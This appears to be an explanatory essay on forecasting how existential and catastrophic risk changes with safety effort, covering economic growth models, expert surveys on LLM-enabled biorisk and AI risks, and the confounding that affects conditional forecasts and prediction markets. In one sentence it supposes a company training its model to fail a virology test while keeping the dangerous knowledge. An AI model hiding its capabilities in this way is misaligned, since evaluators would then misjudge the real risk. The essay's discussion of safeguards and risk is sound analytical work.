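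A falling hazard rate isn't enough for long-term survival, because the sum of all future rates also has to be finite. In this model, the sum is finite only if γ is above 1. When γ equals 1, the rate falls in proportion to 1 divided by time, which is too slow to keep the sum finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain. When γ is below 1, the rate settles at a positive level, and catastrophe is also eventually certain.

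### How fast the risk would fall

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the economy's potential grows by 2% a year and γ is 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year. The rate peaks at 0.18% roughly 25 years from now. The chance of surviving all later man-made danger, not just the next century's, is about 65%.

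They chose α and β partly to make the picture clear, so neither the date of the peak nor the 65% is a forecast. The formula for the eventual decline is more informative:

yearly fall in the hazard rate = growth rate × (β − α)(γ − 1) ÷ (β + γ − 1)

With the simulation's values, this is 0.4% a year. Reducing the risk from 1 in 3 to 1 in 6 in the illustration took 1.85% a year, which would require a γ of about 26 in this model, while macroeconomists commonly use estimates of 2 or less. The fall is faster just after the peak, while *V* is still rising, but growing wealth alone gives only weak support for a response as large as the one Ord expects.

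The result depends heavily on how safety spending works. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider a version in which society adds independent safeguards to each risky activity, and each safeguard stops a fixed fraction of the accidents that the others miss. The hazard rate then eventually falls by (γ − 1) times the growth rate, or 1% a year with the same numbers. A γ of just over 1.9 would be enough for a fall of 1.85% a year.

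Safety spending can also rise while the risk is still rising, so more spending doesn't prove that the risk has started to fall. In the main simulation, the planner spends nothing until the risk peaks, which doesn't fit a century in which both safety spending and the danger have arguably grown. If the first small sacrifices are extremely effective, the planner makes some from the beginning, but for decades technology still raises the risk faster than they reduce it.

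All of this concerns state risk, the danger from technologies that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals. Transition risk is the danger from developing new ones. Jones compared it to Russian roulette, where each new technology is another pull of the trigger. Developing technologies faster means facing the same risks sooner, while stopping permanently avoids the remaining ones.

In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that earlier studies treated stagnation as perfectly safe. They argue that if dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high. They add a qualification, quoted in the business blog 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest growth rate may have a limit if running more experiments at once raises the danger more than proportionally.

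### Shulman's objection

The planner who weighs the whole world's consumption against its safety does not exist. A commenter on the 2019 forum post quotes Carl Shulman, a catastrophic risk researcher, who thinks that supposing such a planner assumes away most of the problem. He argues that a world that made these decisions collectively would have no nuclear arsenals, since it would have no reason to arm against itself. It would also have learned enough from SARS to stop Covid, and would spend far more on clean energy and AI safety.

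Shulman gives two reasons why the real world behaves differently. The first is free-riding, because even the largest country has only a small share of the world's people, politicians care about their own terms of office, and each voter or donor gets only a tiny part of the benefit of a safer world. The second is conflict, because a country that fears conquest may build dangerous weapons no matter how rich it becomes.

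Free-riding alone would delay the fall in risk without preventing it. Suppose that ten equal countries replace the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Each bears the full burden of its own restraint but counts only the benefit to its own people, a tenth of the total. If *V* stays the same, they start restraining themselves about 77 years later than the planner would. By then the hazard rate has risen from 0.18% to 0.8%, and the chance of catastrophe during the delay is 28%, compared with less than 13% under the planner. The rate eventually falls as fast as it would have under the planner.

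Conflict is a more serious problem for the model, because it can break the link between wealth and safety. If rich countries spend part of each year's growth on weapons, growth adds directly to the danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar among companies racing to build AI that matches people in most kinds of work. In their model, firms race once the market is large enough, even though they expect success to leave them worse off, and more resources always bring the technology sooner. By contrast, Currie's *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026), a draft with a more general model of racing, finds that competitors who gain consumption by racing stop once they are rich enough, though the outcome is often still inefficient.

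The free-riding objection also applies to Jones's evidence. Most health spending protects the people who pay for it or their fellow citizens, so there is little free-riding. The growth in health spending shows that richer people value their lives more, but not that they will pay to protect the rest of the world. Spending on alternative energy is better evidence, since much of the benefit goes to foreigners.

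Trammell and Aschenbrenner have partly accepted the point. In 2019 Trammell suggested comparing the planner's choice with what separate countries would spend. In their 2024 paper, they warn that their results assume the best possible policy, and that bad policy could weaken or even reverse them. They add that slowing technology down would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. That is a reasonable reply about whether to slow growth, but it doesn't help much with predicting effort, because a forecaster needs to know how large the policy failure is.

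One of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own calculations suggests that the gap between actual safety spending and the planner's choice is very large. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimated what spending $400 billion on catastrophic risk over a decade could achieve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this is about 0.06% of the world's consumption over that decade and would cut the risk by more than 5%, which implies a β of at least 86. At that β, the planner in their simulation would now give up at least 3% of consumption, or more than $2 trillion a year. Ord put spending aimed specifically at existential risk at about $100 million in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal, including the cost of regulation, but actual spending would have to be over 20,000 times Ord's figure to match the planner's. Either safety spending is much less effective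 than Shulman and Thornley believe, or the world spends far less on safety than the planner would.

### The paradox of doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the motive to prevent it, because people value future benefits less if they might not be around to enjoy them. This is nearly the opposite of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion. Growiec and Prettner also ask whether the death of one person and the death of everyone have the same effect on patience.

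In each period of their model, each person dies with probability *m* and humanity goes extinct with probability *M*. A purely selfish person discounts the future by roughly *m* + *M* and has no reason to distinguish between the two risks. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants worries less about *m*, because children replace those who die, but having children doesn't protect against extinction. In a family of constant size, births fully offset ordinary deaths, and the discount rate is just *M*.

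Such a family values a benefit fifty years away at 95% of the same benefit today if *M* is 0.1% a year, but at only 61% if *M* is 1%. Growiec and Prettner suggest this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing climate change, pandemics and disasters from AI.

Extinction risk makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner less patient too, since *V* counts only the futures that people survive to see. The results differ because the planner can reduce the hazard rate by spending more, whereas nobody in Growiec and Prettner's model can change the constant *M*. Suppose, for example, that welfare is the same every year and people discount the future by 2% a year for other reasons. The value of the future, in years of present welfare, is then 1 ÷ (2% + the total hazard rate). The last column gives the most that people would sacrifice to permanently halve the part of the hazard they can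 control.

| Hazard people can control | Hazard nobody can control | Value of halving the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | None | 1.2 years of welfare |
| 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 0.5 years |
| 1% a year | None | 6.7 years |

Adding a danger that nobody can control cuts people's motivation to reduce the controllable danger by more than half, as the paradox predicts. But if the controllable danger is ten times as large, people would pay almost six times as much to halve it, even though they would be less patient.

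The paradox returns if a given effort removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed fraction. Lowering the yearly hazard by 0.05 percentage points is worth 1.2 years of welfare when the hazard is 0.1%, but only 0.6 years when it is 1%. Vaccines and laboratory inspections probably remove something closer to a fixed fraction of the risk, which supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's view. Even for fractional cuts, impatience outweighs the larger reduction in risk once the danger is extreme. In this example, a lasting 1% cut in the hazard rate starts to lose value once the rate passes 2% a year.

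Convincing people that they are probably doomed whatever they do may therefore discourage them from acting, while convincing them that they face a large danger they can reduce should encourage them. In an earlier paper, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner accept that growing awareness of danger should eventually bring the risk down unless something such as poor coordination prevents it. They also warn that a powerful AI system's values might become fixed before people realised that consumption was adding to the danger, and safety spending would then come too late.

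### What forecasters expect

Another way to predict the course of risk is to ask people with a good forecasting record. Clancy, who studies innovation policy, used answers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were specialists. They debated their forecasts in groups and then revised them. One question was how likely a genetically engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period.

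| Median answer | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

The specialists' figure rises by nearly 7 percentage points in the 20 years to 2050, but by just over 2 in the following 50. Clancy converted the answers into yearly rates. Between 2050 and 2100, the specialists' estimated chance of avoiding such a pandemic falls from 92% to 89.75%, which works out to a risk of about 0.05% a year.

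| Implied yearly rate | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Specialists | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |

Both groups' answers imply that the danger will rise until the middle of the century and then fall, like the planner's curve. But some of the specialists' drop may have nothing to do with pandemics. If forecasters expect AI to transform or destroy the world first, they will give a lower probability to a pandemic late in the century. Clancy tried to remove this effect, along with the effect of other extinction risks. With that adjustment, the specialists' rate falls from 0.41% to 0.13%, while the superforecasters' still falls only from 0.06% to 0.05%.

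An expected fall in the rate can greatly reduce the estimated risk. Using the specialists' adjusted rates, the chance of such a pandemic from 2030 to 2100 would be 25% if the rate stayed at 0.41%, but 14% if it dropped to 0.13% in 2050. For the superforecasters, the corresponding chances are 4.1% and 3.6%, so the fall makes little difference. A pandemic that killed 1% of humanity would be far short of an existential catastrophe, and the risk of an existential catastrophe may not change over time in the same way.

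Clancy calls this weak evidence. Most of the changes are much smaller than the differences between individual forecasters, and only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity. The rates also come from comparing group medians, and the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100. Some participants may have failed to add enough risk for the extra 50 years. The implied rate for natural pandemics also falls after 2050, by about two-thirds among specialists before any adjustment. The specialists may have expected better vaccines and monitoring, but careless scaling would also produce a fall.

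Even if forecasters expect risk to fall, their answers don't show how much of the fall they attribute to future effort. Clancy thinks science will probably respond to new biological threats, as it has before. But a smooth decline in risk would still be surprising, because governments alternate between panic and neglect in this field.

### Turning announced effort into lower risk

Governments and companies announce effort in dollars, staff or months of delay, but even a large announced effort may reduce risk only a little. To estimate the effect, a forecaster has to judge whether they will carry out the plan, how much it adds to what would have happened anyway, and how much that addition reduces the risk.

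In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next AI model by at least six weeks to work on security and on keeping its AI aligned with human goals. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026). Its median estimate was that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the announced delay.

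Smaller-scale research at Anthropic and work at other companies continue during the delay. Growth in computing power can also make up for lost time. In a model of AI development from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a lab that pauses for 12 months at the start reaches the final stage only 5.2 months late, because it has more chips when it resumes.

A delay of days or months lowers the risk only if people use the time to make AI safer. Gan separates the danger of running existing models, which builds up every month, from the danger of creating stronger ones, which depends on how far the technology advances. Slowing down prolongs the danger from existing models without reducing the danger from stronger ones. Safety research that protects every later model makes delay worthwhile, but Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive such research is.

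Gan's model uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months. When fitted to the group's judgements, the model implies that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of the hazard, and that a lab devoting all its computing power to safety would halve the hazard in 2.9 months. These figures can roughly illustrate how much the announced delay might reduce the hazard. The illustration assumes that the research protects against all later danger, at every company, and ignores any danger during the delay itself.

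| Extra safety research | Hazard removed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% |
| 2.5 days at the usual level | 0.7% | 74.8% |
| Six weeks at the usual level | 11% | 71% |
| Six weeks with all computing power on safety | 28% | 63% |

A forecaster who treated the announced six weeks as a six-week delay to dangerous AI would expect risk to fall by about 4 percentage points, but the modelled delay is only 2 to 3 days, which would lower risk by a quarter of a point. The benefit could be much larger if Anthropic used the six weeks for safety research that it would not otherwise have done, and shared the results. The forecaster therefore needs to know how the company uses its researchers and chips during that time.

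The 8.3% is still the largest uncertainty. In Gan's simulations, a rule that slows development by reserving computing power for customers and safety work makes a catastrophe more likely if safety research has no effect, because people are exposed to dangerous models for longer.

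## Estimating risk conditional on mitigation

Forecasters mostly rely on judgement because they lack measurements of how much safety work reduces risk. They ask specialists how likely a catastrophe would be at different levels of safety effort. Two recent studies collected these conditional forecasts, one about epidemics and the other about AI. Both concern disasters much smaller than an existential catastrophe, which makes the questions easier to answer.

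### Collecting the estimates

A complete estimate takes five steps:

1. Define the outcome precisely enough that people looking back would agree on whether it had happened. "An epidemic in 2028 that people caused and that killed more than 100,000" will do, but "a serious biological incident" won't.
2. Define the levels of effort. They must not overlap, and together they must cover everything society might do.
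3. Ask each forecaster how likely the outcome is at each level.
4. Ask the same forecaster how likely society is to reach each level.
5. Multiply each risk by the chance of its level and add up the results, as in the averaging formula.

Effort levels are harder to define than outcomes. Each level needs a verifiable threshold and a date before the forecast period begins. Suppose the outcome is an epidemic in 2028, and high effort means governments doubling their biosecurity spending that year. An epidemic early in the year would make governments spend more, so high spending would be correlated with epidemics even if the spending reduced the risk. Asking whether spending doubles by the end of 2027 avoids this problem.

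When there are several forecasters, researchers should calculate each person's overall risk estimate before taking the median. The three forecasters in this table are invented.

| Forecaster | Chance of large effort | Risk with small effort | Risk with large effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| B | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 2% | 3.8% |

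Combining the medians in the first three columns gives 6%, well above the median overall risk of 3.8%. Forecaster A gives the highest risk estimate if effort is small, and may expect a large effort for that reason. Taking the median of each column separately loses that connection.

### Epidemics with and without safeguards

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They put the same questions to 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the study and also ran the tournament that Clancy analysed.

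The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median expert's risk estimates. Participants first estimated the risk unconditionally, then under thirteen assumptions about what large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, would be able to do by early 2026. For one of these abilities, they also estimated the risk with safeguards in place.

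| Condition | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The safeguards had three parts. AI companies would keep the parameters of their most advanced models private, so that nobody could download a model and remove its protections. They would also defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences.

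Together, these measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase from 0.3% to 1.25%, a large effect for rules that mostly concern a few dozen companies. The published figures are only for the measures combined, so a government that could pass only the DNA rule can't tell how much that rule alone would reduce the risk.

Participants gave the 0.3% estimate without any condition, so it should already allow for the chance that AI gains these abilities and the chance that governments respond. The study calls it a baseline, which can make it look like a business-as-usual estimate.

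The 1.25% is harder to interpret because it is conditional on what AI can do but not on safeguards. Strictly speaking, it is therefore also an average over the safeguards that people might adopt. Suppose the median expert thought the full package had a 50% chance of being adopted. The risk without the package would then have to be 2.1%, since half of 0.4% plus half of 2.1% is 1.25%, and the package would reduce the risk by 1.7 percentage points. If the expert instead assumed that nobody would adopt safeguards, the risk without them would be 1.25%, and the package would reduce it by 0.85 percentage points.

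Combining the conditional figures into a prediction requires a forecast of how likely the safeguards were to be adopted, but neither the Forecasting Research Institute's summary nor its memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports one.

The sample was also small. The forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered…* reports that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 3% completed the survey, which they had been told would take 5 to 15 hours. People who already worry about engineered pandemics may be more willing to spend that long on it, which would raise all the estimates. This would affect the comparison between conditions less, because the same people answered under each one. The generalist forecasters, whom the institute had chosen for accuracy, also gave answers similar to the experts' about the effect of AI.

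Another approach is to break the path from AI to an epidemic into steps and estimate each one. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this and estimates an increase from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, with a lower figure if mitigations are in place. This roughly matches the survey's estimate of the danger. The two estimates are not fully independent, however, since the paper had help with a forecasting survey from Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute, according to its acknowledgements.

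### Conditions that came true early

Most of the experts expected AI to gain the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, a few months after they answered, OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The institute thinks AI has probably also met a second condition, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

The forecast did not then need to jump from 0.3% to 1.5%, because a condition can change a forecaster's picture of the world in ways that the real event doesn't. Someone who expects AI to pass a virology test in 2033, and is asked to suppose that it passes by early 2026, will probably imagine that AI in general has advanced much faster than expected. If a model then passes the test while most other things go as expected, the forecaster may decide that the test was easier than it looked.

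A follow-up survey fits this explanation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 matched the virologists. The participants' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the outcome now also included outbreaks that killed fewer people but did $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different participants, and some in the second may have expected good safeguards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

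The main purpose of the follow-up was to see how people would react to a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 novices and gave them eight weeks to learn tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into a ring called a plasmid, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The researchers randomly assigned some novices to use only the internet and others to use language models as well. They had removed the biosecurity safeguards from some of these models.

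| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the trial's two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. The virologists made the worst forecasts, but the samples were small.

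After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change for people who had just learned that AI was much less helpful than they thought. They may have seen mid-2025 models as a poor guide to the models of 2028.

Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts conditional on the results of future trials. The median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. Participants also estimated how likely such results were, whereas the published accounts of the first study give no such estimates for safeguards. They expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so most considered the alarming results very unlikely.

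### AI risks with and without new mitigation

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

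For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

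| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

In the first scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the second, only five were above 10%, though all 24 had at least a 5% chance. The drop from 18 to five suggests a larger effect from mitigation than the figures in the table, where risks fall by between about 40% and 60%. This is because a risk that falls from 11% to 9% is no longer counted, while dangerous capabilities are still counted despite falling by nearly half.

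Neither scenario is precisely defined. In September 2025, for example, the European Union had already passed an AI law whose rules for high-risk systems were due to start the following August. An expert could have counted those rules as an existing practice or as an additional measure. Similarly, a business-as-usual estimate can change a good deal depending on whether it assumes today's effort or policies already adopted.

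"Pragmatic" is even vaguer. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, and the written comments support this. One expert on discrimination was thinking of bias audits, more varied training data and human oversight. Among those who rated the danger of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, several doubted that current approaches would be enough, and one complained that no unified theory explains how such goals emerge.

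As a result, the fall in estimated risk from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks could mean that experts expect weak measures to work well or strong measures to work badly. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations would work, so a minister who wanted the lower risk could not learn from the estimates how to achieve it.

Their methods also include no question about the probability of either scenario. Even with those probabilities, the two scenarios would not be enough for a prediction, because they leave out futures in which governments repeal existing safeguards or take emergency action after a disaster.

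This study's threshold for a catastrophe is far below existential. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage in 2005. Saeri and colleagues contrast their threshold of a million deaths with the 800 million in an earlier forecasting tournament, where the estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. Even 800 million deaths would leave nine-tenths of humanity alive. The 21.5% in the table is therefore not comparable with Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, and measures that halve the risk of a $100 billion loss would not necessarily halve the risk of extinction.

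### Why risk given effort differs from the effect of effort

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone deciding how much effort to make. In a simple example, the world is equally likely to be dangerous or mild, and forecasters can't yet tell which. Governments will learn more later and respond to what they find, so they are more likely to make a large effort if the world is dangerous.

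| World | Probability | Chance of large effort | Risk with small effort | Risk with large effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 50% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Mild | 50% | 20% | 4% | 2% |

Large effort halves the risk in both worlds. But if we learn only that governments have made a large effort, there is an 80% chance that the world is dangerous, and the risk is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

If we learn that they have made a small effort, the world is probably mild, and the risk is

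0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%

The risk is higher given large effort than given small effort, just as people who have just seen a doctor are more likely to be ill. Subtracting one conditional forecast from the other would suggest that mitigation adds 5.2 percentage points of risk. But if governments made a large effort in both worlds, the risk would be 11%, the average of 20% and 2%. If they made a small effort in both, it would be 22%, the average of 40% and 4%, so making a large effort instead of a small one lowers the risk by 11 percentage points.

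Statisticians write the effect of an action with a "do", a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The two quantities are

P(catastrophe | effort) = Σ P(catastrophe | effort, world) × P(world | effort)

P(catastrophe | do(effort)) = Σ P(catastrophe | effort, world) × P(world)

In the first formula, the weights on the two worlds change with the level of effort, because effort is a sign of danger. In the second, they stay at 50%, because choosing to make an effort doesn't change how dangerous the world already was.

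The first formula is the right one for making a prediction. Large and small effort are equally likely overall, so the all-things-considered risk is the average of 16.4% and 11.2%, or 13.8%. Using those two figures to decide what to do, however, would lead to the wrong choice.

The size and direction of the error depend on in which world large effort is more likely. In this table, the chances of large effort in the mild and dangerous worlds always add up to 100%.

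| Chance of large effort in the dangerous world | Risk given large effort | Risk given small effort | Apparent benefit of large effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.6% | 32.8% | 27.2 points |
| 50% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 11.0 points |
| 60% | 12.8% | 18.4% | 5.6 points |
| 70% | 14.6% | 14.8% | 0.2 points |
| 80% | 16.4% | 11.2% | −5.2 points |

The true benefit is 11 points in every row. A forecaster who compares conditional risks gets the right answer only when effort is equally likely in both worlds. The top row could describe a situation where competent governments both invest in safety and manage dangerous technology well. The forecaster would then wrongly attribute to effort the benefits of everything else that competent governments do.

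Health research has the same problem. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight notes that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that vitamin D helps only a little, if at all.

Some of the survey results above clearly don't show cause and effect. A high score on a virology test is evidence that AI has knowledge that could help someone start an epidemic. If a company trained its model to fail the test while keeping that knowledge, the risk would not fall back from 1.5%.

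The estimates for mitigation are less clear. An expert told to suppose that major economies screen DNA orders might imagine that a frightening incident had persuaded them to. That would raise the risk estimate and make screening look less useful than it is. In the Delphi study, the bias could be in the opposite direction. The estimated risk from competition between developers falls from 16.6% to 7% if organisations and governments all make sensible efforts. But if they all did, they would already have overcome much of the rivalry that makes competition dangerous. Part of the fall may therefore reflect that cooperation, and a single government that adopted the same measures alone should expect a smaller reduction.

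### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price of a contract is a forecast. A contract that pays $1 if there is a war and trades at 10 cents implies a 10% chance of war. A conditional prediction market gives a separate forecast of the event for each of several possible decisions.

In the slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson describes how to build a conditional market, using the example of sending troops abroad. One contract pays $1 if the troops move, and another pays $1 if they move and there is a war. If the first costs 20 cents and the second 6 cents, the implied chance of war given a troop movement is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. A second pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay at home. Another design cancels all bets and refunds the traders if the condition isn't met. Hanson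 has proposed that organisations and governments use such markets to choose between policies, a system he calls futarchy.

Suppose prediction markets put the chance of war at 30% if a government moves its troops and 10% if it doesn't. Moving them might provoke a war, but governments also move troops when they expect one. The prices can't show which explanation is right. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, used the choice of an American president to show that a society run by these markets could therefore make the wrong decision. Dynomight made the same argument in 2022, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and gives an example involving nuclear war in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. If traders learned that President Trump had declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, they would worry about clashes between American and Russian aircraft. They would also infer that Trump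 was in an aggressive mood and might do other dangerous things. The price would reflect both concerns, but someone deciding whether to declare the zone needs to know only the risk from declaring it.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision would not solve this, even though it would remove the influence of a president's mood, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way up, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. After a week of trading, the organisers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other. Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point.

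Suppose traders expect to learn the truth about coin B before the market closes. If it always lands heads, the contract price will rise, the organisers will flip the coin and each contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the contract price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. A contract on coin B is therefore worth nearly $1 early in the week, even though everyone knows the coin is slightly less likely to land heads.

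Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid coin B far above coin A. The prices were correct by the close because everyone then knew what coin B was. But Dynomight pointed out that a randomly timed reveal could leave prices wrong even when the decision is made. If the truth about coin B is equally likely to come out before or after the decision, a trader should pay about 74 cents for coin B, and a market that closes before the reveal will choose the wrong coin.

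Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased in both cases and that following them would be a mistake. But he replies that the bias appears only when traders set the price before new information comes out and influences the decision. To avoid this, an organisation can let insiders trade, so that the price includes what they know, and announce the decision time shortly beforehand. If it isn't sure when it will decide, it can open a market just before each possible date and include waiting as an option. Hanson also accepts, in *Decision Selection Bias*, that these markets estimate outcomes conditional on decisions rather than the outcomes that decisions cause.

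A commenter on *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* offered a different defense of the markets, arguing that the distortion is largest for options that nobody expects to be chosen. Traders can safely overpay for an unlikely option because they will probably get a refund. If rising prices made the option likely to win, people who thought it was bad would sell. On this view, prices for losing options are unreliable, but the best option still tends to have the highest price. Dynomight was not persuaded and said the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the prices settle at the right values.

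The two sides disagree less about the theory than about how often real decisions follow the troublesome order. Hanson's conditions seem achievable for a company deciding next week whether to replace its chief executive, but they are much harder to meet for existential risks. Governments decide on mitigation over many years, using intelligence reports and laboratory findings that traders haven't seen, and officials with access to secrets could hardly be allowed to bet on them. The invented worlds above follow the troublesome order, because forecasters give their estimates before governments find out how dangerous the world is. If forecasters already knew, the conditional risks would be 20% and 40% in the dangerous world or 2% and 4% in the mild one, and the difference within each pair would be the true effect of effort.

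Changing how the contracts pay doesn't help. Dynomight proves that if a market cancels its bets whenever the final price is too low, no payout rule can make everyone bid what they believe. Payouts never depend on what would have happened after a cancelled bet, so two traders who agree about the cases where the bet goes ahead should pay the same price, even if they disagree completely about the rest. The government that never tests a forecast of what would happen without a treaty has the same difficulty.

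### Random assignment and questions about interventions

Choosing the level of effort at random removes the link between effort and danger. If a coin toss decided how much effort governments made in the hypothetical case, large effort would be equally likely in both worlds. The conditional risks would then be 11% and 22%, and the difference between them would be the effect of the additional effort.

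*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that a decision rule can reward honest forecasts even if it is very likely to choose the option with the best forecast, as long as some randomness remains. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a simple version for markets on whether scientific results will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments. Each study has the same 5% chance of being repeated, and traders' payoffs on the chosen studies are multiplied by 20. A correct bet that would have earned $1 in an ordinary market earns $20 one time in twenty, so the average reward is the same.

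Governments are unlikely to choose pandemic policies or treaties at random, but they could randomise smaller decisions. A regulator with 200 laboratories to inspect and enough staff for 100 could choose the first 100 by lot, then compare the number of accidents at those laboratories with the number at the rest. This would show whether inspections prevent accidents, but not how much they reduce the chance of a pandemic, because one accident at any laboratory could endanger everyone.

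The Active Site trial worked in a similar way. It randomly assigned which novices used AI, so it could separate the effect of AI on laboratory work from differences in skill or motivation. The forecasters then had to judge what that effect implied for outbreaks. They thought that a trial in which AI made success five times as likely would correspond to roughly twice the outbreak risk, but that doubling is their opinion and was not measured by the trial.

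When a trial is impossible, researchers can still ask forecasters about the effect of the intervention itself. For example, they could ask how likely an epidemic would be if a court ordered DNA screening on a technicality, with no new incident and no change in how worried governments are. Forecasters would then have no reason to treat the rule as a sign of danger, as they might if asked only how likely an epidemic is if governments require screening. Rewording the question takes almost no extra effort, though people may find it hard to ignore the circumstances in which such rules usually appear.

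A more thorough method is to ask forecasters about each possible world separately. In the invented case, a forecaster would give seven numbers: the chance that the world is dangerous, the chance of large effort in each world, and the risk in each world with and without large effort. A researcher can then calculate both the 13.8% prediction and the fall in risk from 22% to 11% that large effort would cause.

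This corrects only for differences the forecaster thought to include. If competent governments are both more likely to make an effort and better at containing accidents, dividing the worlds by danger alone will still attribute to effort some of the risk reduction that comes from competence. Dividing them by both danger and competence would require four kinds of world and at least fifteen estimates, for an outcome that has never happened.

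## Deciding how much to do now when others are expected to act later

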